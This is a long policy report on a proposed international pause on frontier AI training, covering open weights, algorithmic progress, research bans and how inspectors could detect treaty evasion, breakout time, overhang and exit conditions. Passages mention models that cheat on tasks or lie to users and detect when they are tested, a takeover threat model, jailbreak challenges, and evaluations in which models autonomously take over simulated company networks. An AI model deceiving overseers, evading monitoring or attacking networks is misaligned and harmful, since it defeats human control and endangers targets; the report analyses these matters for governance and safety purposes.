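China's decisions matter most for open models, since its companies publish the leading ones. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin write in Delo that Beijing has sent officials to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. The officials came from the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Lee and Hedlin do not report any decision.

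They also doubt that the Chinese government is ready to judge which models are safe to publish. Several agencies share responsibility for AI, and some lack the necessary technical skills. Many of the best experts work at private institutes that can't make a company hand over its model for testing. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, is working on one approach with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing. They would sort models into three zones:

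- Green: the developer may publish the model in full.
- Yellow: the developer releases the model in stages and gives vetted researchers structured access.
- Red: the developer holds back publication until a review is complete.

The scheme is notable because one of its designers competes by publishing models. It is still only a framework, and its effect would depend on who assigned the zones and whether companies could ignore the assignments.

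The United States has mostly treated weights as an export. A Biden administration rule covered the storage of advanced model weights in every country, as well as chip sales. By May 2025 the Trump administration had signalled that it would repeal the rule, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk in June 2026 that the administration was not enforcing the earlier export controls on models. The administration had nevertheless just imposed new controls on Claude Fable 5.

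Controls on access can also limit distillation, because distillation requires sending questions to a model and collecting its answers. The Fable 5 letter seems to have had a different purpose, but it would have cut off foreign companies that wanted to copy the model, and it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Such an order is poorly targeted at distillation, since nearly all the people it shuts out have no plan to train a model.

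American officials have limited means to test models before release. Delo puts the budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute. If a pause included rules on publication, somebody would have to test the models that companies wanted to publish, and neither the American nor the Chinese government looks well equipped to do it.

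### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. A pause would strengthen this argument because it would legally protect today's leaders from anyone who might build a better model. Those companies could then raise prices or drop customers with little fear of losing business. Open models would be one of the few remaining sources of competition, because any company with enough chips can run them and sell the service.

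Open weights are also useful for research, because scientists need to inspect and change a model's weights to study how it represents ideas internally or to test whether its safeguards survive tampering. Nvidia organised a letter supporting open-weight models on grounds of open science, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since people who run their own models need chips, but safety researchers rely on open weights too. A pause meant to give safety researchers time to solve alignment would make little sense if it took away the models they study.

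Poorer countries have a further reason to want open models. A government that relies on Astra depends on OpenAI and the United States, and the Fable 5 episode showed how suddenly foreign users can lose access. MIRI's draft would give vetoes to the two countries that are home to nearly all the leading developers. Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could stop countries outside the treaty from using members' models over the internet. A government with its own copy of a good model would be less vulnerable to such pressure, so banning open weights could make it harder to persuade poorer countries to join.

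None of this requires every model to be open. *Beyond the binary* argues that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has established how to publish a model safely. A pause could leave alone the models that are already public and allow new small ones, while forbidding developers to publish anything more capable until independent testers had cleared it. Researchers could study the stronger models inside secure facilities, and poorer countries could receive guaranteed access at a fixed price. MIRI's draft already includes a technical body that could do the testing, but its powers under Article XIII cover only models trained under the treaty. Governments would have to extend those powers to Astra and other existing closed models.

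A rule against publishing frontier model weights would be easier to check than most of the treaty, because anyone can see when weights are published and only a few companies have them. It would not prevent a secret transfer to an ally. Regulators would also have to judge a model correctly before allowing its release, because they could not recall the weights if it proved dangerous.

A pause would at least give testers more time. Now, if a company waits a year to publish a model, nobody may want it any more. If the frontier stopped advancing, the model would be almost as useful after a year of testing as on the day the company finished it.

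## Would AI stop improving if large training runs stopped?

AI would keep improving after a ban on large training runs, though probably more slowly. As methods improve, a training run of the same size, say 10^24 FLOP, produces a better model each year. Developers can also train existing models a little further, let them compute for longer or give them better tools, and they can use AI systems to find further improvements. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training. Those research rules would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, and harder for scientists to accept.

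### The same ability from fewer FLOP

Algorithmic progress comes from better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient ways of adjusting the weights. MIRI takes its threefold yearly rate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year.

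Later estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the rate at about sixfold a year, and MIRI suggested that it might be as high as sixtyfold. The tenfold gap shows how poorly anyone can measure this rate. Estimates depend partly on what counts as progress. Scores on reasoning tests reflect post-training as well as skill at predicting text, and a developer who can study or distil a rival's model needs fewer FLOP than the first developer to reach that level.

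Take a model as capable as Astra, which needs roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. To fit under MIRI's limit of 10^24, that figure has to fall by a factor of 500. If efficiency improves by a factor r each year, this takes

t = ln 500 ÷ ln r years.

For r = 3, that is 6.21 ÷ 1.10, or about 5.7 years. The last column below repeats the calculation for 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which nobody would need approval.

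| Yearly gain in efficiency | Astra's equal fits under 10^24 FLOP | Astra's equal fits under 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| Sixfold | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI would leave unmonitored, can perform 10^22 FLOP in a week. At the slowest of these rates, someone could privately build a system as capable as Astra about ten years into a pause. At the fastest, it would take under three years. Scher and colleagues argue that at the threefold rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to watch would shrink to a third of its size each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

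Extrapolating from these rates may overestimate or underestimate progress during a pause. The estimates come from years in which developers had more and more chips for experiments, and a pause would end that growth. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) also cites evidence that several of the most important innovations give different benefits in small and large training runs. If a method helps mainly in large runs, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP gains little from it. However, a single discovery can sometimes speed up progress sharply. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress. Another discovery of that size would shorten the 5.7 years to 3.9. MIRI's team thinks there is plenty of room for one, because people learn from far less data than language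 models do.

### Improving a model that already exists

DeepSeek's R1 shows how much post-training can add. In January 2025 the company reported that reinforcement learning had raised an early version of the model from 15.6 to 71 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. It later disclosed that this training had occupied 512 H800 chips for 198 hours. An H800 computes about as fast as an H100, so at 40 per cent of full speed the run came to

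512 × 198 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models would have narrowly prohibited that run. If its methods had been one and a half times as efficient, DeepSeek could have done the run legally with inspectors' approval.

The same model reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. This used 64 times as much computing per question but did not change the model's weights, so a limit on training would not prevent it. A hardwired pause could make such methods more common, since cheap and plentiful inference-only chips could let developers use far more computing on each answer.

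Better software around a model helps too. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) examined techniques such as giving a model tools, prompting it more cleverly and having it work through a task in steps, and expressed each gain as the extra training computation needed to match it. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning usually cost under 1 per cent as much as the original training. At Ho's rate, a fivefold gain equals about a year and a half of algorithmic progress. But the paper covered models from 2023 and earlier. Developers now build many of these techniques into their products, so another round would probably add less to Astra than the first did to its predecessors.

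Some of this work would continue even under a strict halt. The AI Futures Project expects that if American companies had to spend all their computing on outside customers, engineers would still make inference cheaper, and the companies might generate training data and store it for later.

### AI systems as researchers

Amodei, in a passage Lifland quotes, describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum. At the modest end, models write code for filtering data or speed up the arithmetic on chips, as they have for years. At the far end, a model would build its successor, and the successor would build another, without people intervening or understanding the process. Amodei calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and says AI can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

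A ban on training would stop OpenAI from building a successor to Astra, but the company could still run thousands of copies of Astra to look for better methods. Those copies could push algorithmic progress above its historical rate if the bottleneck in research is ideas and programming, but they would spend most of their time waiting if it is chips for experiments. Scher notes that public evidence doesn't settle which is the bottleneck.

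MIRI's draft relies on an August 2025 assessment that running existing models could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. That would make a pause harder to police, because governments can keep track of the experts a secret project now needs. Once AI can do the research, such a project will need only chips and a copy of the model.

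### How much time would slower development buy?

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how computing power and research effort lead to more capable AI. It has used the model to estimate the effects of several pacing measures, all milder than an international pause. The first three rows below come from Lifland and the last from Larsen and Dean.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Milestone delayed |
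|---|---|---|
| Six-week halt to pretraining, with other research continuing | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before a new model may help with capabilities research | About 2 weeks; about 4 weeks | Full automation of AI research; automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same wait set at 60–90 days | About 2 months; 3.5–5 months | Full automation of AI research; automation of nearly all white-collar work |
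| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion (runaway progress driven by AI research) |

The halt to pretraining does little to slow progress because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and the run planned for January can use the results. The delay could still grow, since Anthropic will postpone the run again if its safeguards are not good enough by then, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

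A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. The wait recurs with every new model and matters more as AI does more of the research, so it delays the later milestone more than the earlier one. The cap has a larger effect because it reduces the computing power available for research every day.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. He acknowledges that he is being generous in assuming that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. But Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in small steps might avoid much of the delay. Larsen and Dean call their year a rough estimate, and say they published quickly and are not very confident in any one detail of the plan.

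The inputs are also partly guesswork. For a set of runs in August, the AI Futures Project used the median assumptions of two of its researchers. It assumed that companies would keep 5 per cent of their computing for capabilities research, and that their safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5 per cent. If safety research contributed more than that, the rule would delay progress by less.

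Anthropic's 14-day wait has drawn both scorn and cautious praise. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep working with its older models while it waits. Lifland calls the commitment "non-negligible" and values the practice it would give, but he wants a longer wait than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. In August the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

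The timing of the delay also matters. According to the AI Futures Project, a constant cap gains most of its time while AI is still fairly weak, whereas a waiting period slows progress more as AI becomes more capable. The group would rather have the extra time late, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety research, so a few months then could be worth more than a year now.

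Banning large runs could still achieve more than a few days' delay. Anthropic's big run will happen later, whereas MIRI's draft would prevent it altogether, along with the large experiments that show which small discoveries hold up at scale.

### Why MIRI would restrict research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but that a treaty limiting only chips would become a little less effective each year. They worry more about a sudden discovery than about steady progress, because it might come without warning. They also worry that approaches other than today's deep learning might need so little computing power that limits on chips would be useless.

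Article VIII of their draft restricts research on methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on ways of training outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips or ways to make them. The treaty's technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which would have to stop. Member states could not fund or teach prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for a specific job, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

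The ban could be useful even if some people broke it. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. As a crude illustration, if progress slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its old pace, closing the factor of 500 between Astra and the treaty limit would take 57 years if the old pace was Ho's rate and 15 if it was the sixtyfold rate. It would probably take less, since the remaining researchers could pick the most promising ideas first. Scher calls the guess speculative and says it depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban. The threat of prison also would not deter copies of an AI model from doing the research.

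### How inspectors could check a research ban

Much AI research needs very little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which Scher cites, examined the innovations behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of these innovations with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. That is half the size of the largest cluster MIRI would leave unmonitored and a tenth of the FLOP at which a training run would need approval. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

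The researchers would still have to find out whether an idea works at scale, and many that look good in small experiments don't. Larger tests need more chips and are easier to notice. Inspectors could also read the code of every training run on monitored chips and look for unpublished methods. A secret team that discovered a new method couldn't use it in a large declared data centre without revealing it to the inspectors. Scher considers this check especially valuable, though it doesn't cover training in a secret data centre.

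It is one of 28 measures in Scher's catalogue. For companies the authorities already know, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, he favours automated checks. Software would screen a company's code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so inspectors wouldn't have to see trade secrets. Auditors could work at the company full time, as resident inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Independent testers could look for gains in a model's abilities that its declared training doesn't explain. A surprising score would only be a reason to investigate, because tests can't yet establish the most a model can do, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

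Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could copy this and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher also lists interviews, sting operations and polygraphs, but notes that scientists have not found polygraphs reliable for screening.

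Governments would have a manageable number of people to watch if they limited themselves to the core of the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI, which is far too many to interview.

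### Training spread over many sites

A ban would give cheats a reason to split a large training run across many sites, even though training requires constant communication between chips. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that several sites with, say, 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

How serious this is depends on which training run the treaty has to prevent. If slow connections between sites caused no delay, 24 sites with 16 H100s each could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month, while a single site would need two years. Matching Astra's training within a year would take about a thousand such sites, with 16,000 chips in total, and each extra site would make it more likely that a neighbour, supplier or employee reveals the operation. In practice, slow connections would delay training, so a cheat would need more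 chips or more time than this.

MIRI's draft counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, so splitting a large training run across several sites would be illegal even if each site was below the limit. This rule would help more with prosecuting violations than with finding them. Slow outside connections would stop known data centres from taking part, but nobody could impose them on undiscovered sites. Better methods for distributed training would make this kind of cheating easier, which is why the draft restricts research on them.

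### Could the ban be narrow?

MIRI's team hopes that the ban would do negligible harm outside AI, but concedes that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". The boundary is hard to draw because a more efficient way to train a model for medical diagnosis may also work for a general-purpose model. The AI Futures Project expects most research at AI companies to mix safety with capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart. A ban could therefore cover much alignment research too.

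The AI Futures Project suggests that American companies could get around the problem by publishing the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly worked on capabilities would then be giving its discoveries to competitors. Under an international research ban this would backfire, because publication would give the same discoveries to anyone trying to evade the treaty. Scher's catalogue instead includes review of sensitive papers before publication.

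Governments have restricted research before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing what the magazine presented as the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography. Biologists set a gentler precedent at the Asilomar conference in 1975, when they agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

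AI researchers would be harder to restrain than bomb designers because the methods are already widely known and the equipment is sold commercially. Scher warns that governments could misuse enforcement tools for political repression, surveillance or suppressing legitimate research. Monitoring inference may be the most intrusive of these tools. To prevent anyone from using an existing model for forbidden research, software would have to examine everyone's prompts and the model's answers, including those of people who have never trained a model. Many companies already screen conversations for misuse, but a treaty would make screening a condition of using AI at all, and foreign inspectors would want proof that it covered everyone.

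Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence threatens liberty far more, because on the present course perhaps one to ten people would control it. Their proposal would limit the scope of the new powers and put them under multilateral control. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close and a ban would delay it for long. Someone who doubts either point would have to accept definite losses of privacy and scientific freedom for an uncertain gain.

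The restrictions would hinder alignment research considerably less if the technical body rarely prohibited research and placed doubtful work in the controlled class. Alignment researchers could then continue their work under inspection. But the inspectors would come from the United States and China, so both countries would learn early of any discovery that made training cheaper.

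## How long could a pause last, and what would happen when it ended?

The proposed pauses would last from five years to several decades. A pause that held would delay a takeover by superintelligence for that long, but the danger would return when the pause ended unless researchers had learned how to make superintelligence safe. The danger could also return early, because a government that kept its AI chips and abandoned the pause might need only weeks or months to train a prohibited model.

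### Why a pause delays a takeover but doesn't rule one out

The fear of a takeover comes from how developers train models. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit a model's weights by hand to give it a particular goal, so developers reward the behaviour they want and hope it carries over to new situations. Today's models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts. For now, people can catch and retrain a model that does this, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might be able to stop them.

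A pause doesn't solve that problem by itself. If developers resumed training ten years later with the same methods, they would run the same risk. To remove it, researchers would need a reliable way to give a model the goals they intend, or at least to find out when it has others. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in models far more capable than today's, which nobody could study during a pause. Amodei thinks researchers can still learn a lot from existing models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in the September essay that The Indian Express quotes. Researchers certainly have unfinished work on those models, which are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, but a method that worked on Astra might fail on a superintelligence.

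A longer pause gives researchers more time, but it also gives cheats more chances. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Some invented numbers show how the balance could shift. Suppose each year of the pause carries a 2 per cent chance that someone breaks it and causes a takeover, while each year of research cuts the danger of a lawfully built superintelligence by a tenth. If that danger is now 30 per cent, waiting one more year brings the total risk to

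0.02 + 0.98 × 0.27 ≈ 0.285,

which is lower than 0.30, so waiting is safer. Once research has cut the danger to 10 per cent, another year brings the total to

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.09 ≈ 0.108,

and waiting has become slightly riskier than going ahead. A 10 per cent chance of a takeover would still be appalling. To get it much lower, governments would have to make the pause harder to break.

### How quickly could someone build a prohibited model?

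Breakout time is how long a party that abandons the pause would need to build a prohibited model. The term comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. For AI, the easiest part to calculate is the training run:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of full speed).

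Repeating Astra's run of roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 100,000 H100s about five months. This assumes the chips run at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent of full speed, which gives a total of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

| H100-equivalents | Run the size of Astra's | Run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 5 months | About 4 years |
| 1 million | About 2 weeks | About 5 months |
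| 10 million | About 1.5 days | About 2 weeks |

A real breakout would probably take longer than this. The government would have to connect the chips, prepare the data and recover from failed runs, with engineers who might not have trained a large model for years. If it had no suitable data centre, it would first have to build one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the quickest plan for a gigawatt site allows twelve months. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need, or whether today's methods could produce one.

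Breakout time gets shorter the later a pause begins. Suppose a dangerous model would need 5 × 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, which a million chips could perform in about five months. If the pause began a year later, when methods were three times as efficient and the government had twice as many chips, the same model would take 24 days. The government could also start from a more capable model's weights and use that model to help with the remaining research. The last steps towards superintelligence might therefore go faster than the earlier ones.

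Governments could set a treaty's limits by choosing a minimum breakout time, say two years, and restricting chips and models until they thought a breakout would take at least that long. They might have to delete the weights of the strongest closed models, although this would not remove copies of open-weight models. Their estimate of the breakout time would be rough, so they would need a wide margin.

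Breakout times would also differ between countries. William Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. If he is right, the United States could break out faster than China, and China might demand cuts to the American stock of chips before agreeing to pause.

The faster other governments can react, the shorter the breakout time they can tolerate. MIRI's draft treaty gathers chips into declared buildings partly so that others can monitor them and, if necessary, disable them quickly. Finke mentions a proposal in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Without such a mechanism, a government with millions of idle or easily diverted chips might finish a training run before the others agreed on a response.

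### Would AI leap ahead when the pause ended?

Unused chips and methods could build up during a pause, creating an "overhang" that developers could use all at once when it ended. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* illustrates the worry with a five-year ban that governments then lift completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can immediately train with far more computing power when it ends, and AI may jump to the level it would have reached without the ban. If the world had ten times as many chips by then and methods were ten times as efficient, five months of training could achieve as much as a hundred Astra-sized runs do today.

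Such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress. Safety researchers would have little time to study each new level of ability before the next one arrived, and society would have little time to adapt its laws, security and jobs. The chips that would make the jump possible could also let a government break out of the pause early, so the pause becomes less stable as the stock of chips grows.

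The most direct remedy is to stop chips from accumulating. Under MIRI's draft, the stock of training-capable chips could grow every year. The hardwired pause would replace those chips with inference-only ones, so developers would have to wait for new hardware before they could resume training. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for halting chip production itself, because chips are the only physical choke point in the AI supply chain. It adds that governments must act soon, because stopping is quickly becoming economically and politically harder. None of these measures would stop methods from improving, which is one reason MIRI also wants to restrict research.

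Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Finke envisages raising the amount of computation a training run may use in steps. If the limit started at MIRI's 10^24 FLOP and tripled every year, it would take almost six years to reach the size of Astra's run. Researchers could examine the models at each step, and governments could stop raising the limit if the researchers found a problem. This works only while the parties obey the treaty. If the treaty collapsed, developers could use the whole overhang at once.

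AI Impacts doubts that a large jump is likely, because it found hardly any in the history of other technologies. It searched several hundred graphs for steady trends that were interrupted by an outside event and then caught up quickly. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War halted attempts on the record while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Progress remained slow until 1963, when a jet-powered car first took the record. The record then rose very fast for two years before slowing, but it never quite returned to its old trend. The US Navy between the world wars comes up as another possible case in a LessWrong discussion, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, but the navies of the other great powers did not follow the same pattern.

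Nuclear power is another example. Its supporters hope that lighter regulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build. They don't expect the industry to catch up with its 1960s trend, which would require costs to fall a millionfold.

AI Impacts suggests that bans drive away investors and skilled people, and that suppliers make slower progress after losing a major customer. The argument about suppliers is weaker for a pause that keeps inference legal. Millions of people would go on paying to use existing models, so chipmakers would still have customers and a reason to improve their products. A reader of AI Impacts also argues that most technologies advance only as fast as research on them, while AI may mainly need computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. The historical record is therefore a reason not to assume a jump in progress when a pause ends, but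 it is weak evidence that it would be safe to let chips accumulate during a pause.

### What conditions would end a pause?

Finke examined how governments might end an agreement like MIRI's, assuming that China and the members of NATO had signed it. None of the earlier treaties in the paper, which include the main nuclear agreements and the Paris Agreement on climate change, lists conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

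Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing the limits. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave governments some freedom to change their minds, and have worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
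| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Finke gives most weight to tracking the danger, which favours the last condition. Preparation here includes both alignment research and society's ability to withstand cyberattacks or economic upheaval. MIRI's conditions combine several of these rows, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact details open.

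Turning "better prepared" into a test is hard. Governments could ask a council of experts to estimate the chance that unrestricted AI would cause human extinction within, say, 25 years. But the experts might accept more or less risk than the governments do, or care less about unemployment. The council could instead require a particular achievement, such as a mathematical proof that a system is safe, a model that nobody can jailbreak, or a complete explanation of how a model produces its outputs. Finke considers none of these sufficient alone.

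The jailbreak test shows how easily governments could relax limits too soon. In *Constitutional classifiers* (2025), which Finke cites, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that had counted the first result as a pass would have relaxed its limits based on a defence that soon failed.

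Counting incidents has other drawbacks. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause more incidents. The AI Risk Repository, a database, attributed 211 of the 370 incidents it recorded in 2025 to malicious actors. Even a year without incidents would be little evidence that models not yet built would be safe.

Finke recommends deciding on the conditions later, because nobody can write a good test today. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not then agree to them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

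Finke's proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study damage to the ozone layer two years before they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would set the limits before the study, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

### Who would decide that the conditions had been met?

If, after five years, the American government believed researchers had solved alignment and the Chinese government didn't, the limits would stay under MIRI's draft, because China could veto any change. Under Finke's plan, the same dispute could end the pause, because the parties would have to agree to extend it.

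Finke suggests that if unanimous agreement looks too unlikely, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. That might overcome a small country's objections, but neither the United States nor China would readily let others outvote it. Even a condition that looks objective could give one government a veto. For example, if the treaty required China to join a global AI project before the limits rose, China could prolong the pause by staying out.

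Both governments would also face pressure from people with a stake in the answer. AI companies would try to satisfy the wording of any condition, whether or not their models were safe, while others might try to prolong the pause after the danger had passed. As a first step, Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and how to address them, and expects many contradictory answers today, but also some agreement that might surprise both sides.

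A government that lost the argument could try to leave. Finke would let a party withdraw after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. The notice period is based on roughly the shortest time in which a country outside the agreement could build a data centre if it obtained enough chips to match the members. But a member might already have the chips, and with a million of them it could train a model the size of Astra within two weeks of the notice expiring. Its rivals would know this and might start preparing on the day they received the notice.

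If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. General treaty law would then make it hard to leave without everyone's consent, unless the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or circumstances had changed fundamentally. Governments could still argue over whether either exception applied. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members don't recognise it, and the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. A disputed exit from an AI pause would be more urgent, because the other parties would have to decide whether to resume training before the dispute was settled.

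### Fixed terms and open-ended pauses

A fixed term is simple to write and gives governments a way out if they change their minds, but everyone would also know when to prepare for a race. Finke expects that developers who didn't expect renewal would spend the agreement's last years preparing, and that companies would concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision.

AI Impacts thinks temporary bans usually last. The political coalition that won the ban still exists when the term ends, while the industry that opposed it has probably lost money and influence. When governments do lift a ban, they often keep stricter rules than before, as they did after the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. A large overhang could make them even more reluctant to lift a ban on AI.

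That argument fits national regulation better than a treaty, which one major government can cause to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was extended once, for five years. Russia suspended its participation before the extension ran out, and the treaty has since expired.

The AI Futures Project proposes a temporary pause in the United States with a more modest aim. It would give officials time to prepare rules that let training resume at a slower pace. Officials could do this much sooner than researchers could solve alignment, but the country would then move from a pause to pacing and still face the risks that pacing does not remove.

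Many people who favour a short pause expect AI to do much of the safety research. Thousands of copies of a capable model could run experiments day and night and perhaps do decades of human work in a year or two. OpenAI formed a team to automate alignment research in 2023 but later disbanded it. Scher and colleagues describe such automation as a key focus of Anthropic's alignment scientists.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that this might work if developers were much more careful than they are now, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. They wrote in 2025 that the companies had not published detailed plans for doing it. Early systems with human-level ability might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones would be more likely to cause the disaster they were supposed to prevent. Developers would also need systems that shared their aims, or a way to get honest work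 out of systems that didn't. Scher and colleagues consider both unlikely and doubt that anyone could be confident of having achieved either.

A pause would change this argument, because the AI systems doing research would stay at roughly the level of the models that existed when it began. Starting the pause later would provide better assistants for alignment research, but it would also shorten the breakout time, since the same assistants could help a party that cheated. People would also have to check the assistants' work. It is much easier to verify that a program runs faster than that a future superintelligence will behave well, so the speed of human judgement might limit progress however many copies of a model were working.

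Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race. They want the option of a much longer pause because experts disagree widely about how hard alignment is. They also think governments would need years to deal with misuse, unemployment and concentration of power, even if alignment proved easy. If AI solved alignment in two years, the United States and China could agree to end an open-ended pause then. If they had agreed to only a two-year pause and the research failed, they would need a new agreement just as their developers were preparing to restart.

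## Could existing models still be used for cyberattacks and biological weapons?

Existing models could still be misused during a pause on training because they would remain in service. They can already take over a poorly defended computer network with little human help. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI gave novices little help, but the trial tested models from mid-2025. Anthropic thinks its newer Mythos 5 could significantly help a well-funded group that obtained it without safeguards. With or without a pause, governments that wanted to reduce these dangers would have to control how people use existing models and protect the likely targets.

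### What current models can do in a cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

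By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also took over a second network, built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, though no earlier model had managed this at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first network in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

Anthropic achieved this improvement within a single model. A treaty that allowed some further training of existing models, as MIRI's draft does, might therefore allow similar gains. Attackers could also get better results from an unchanged model by letting it use more tokens. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit.

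Even a 30 per cent success rate is useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob. Suppose a model attacks ten equally weak networks, with a 30 per cent chance against each, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it takes over at least one is

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97.

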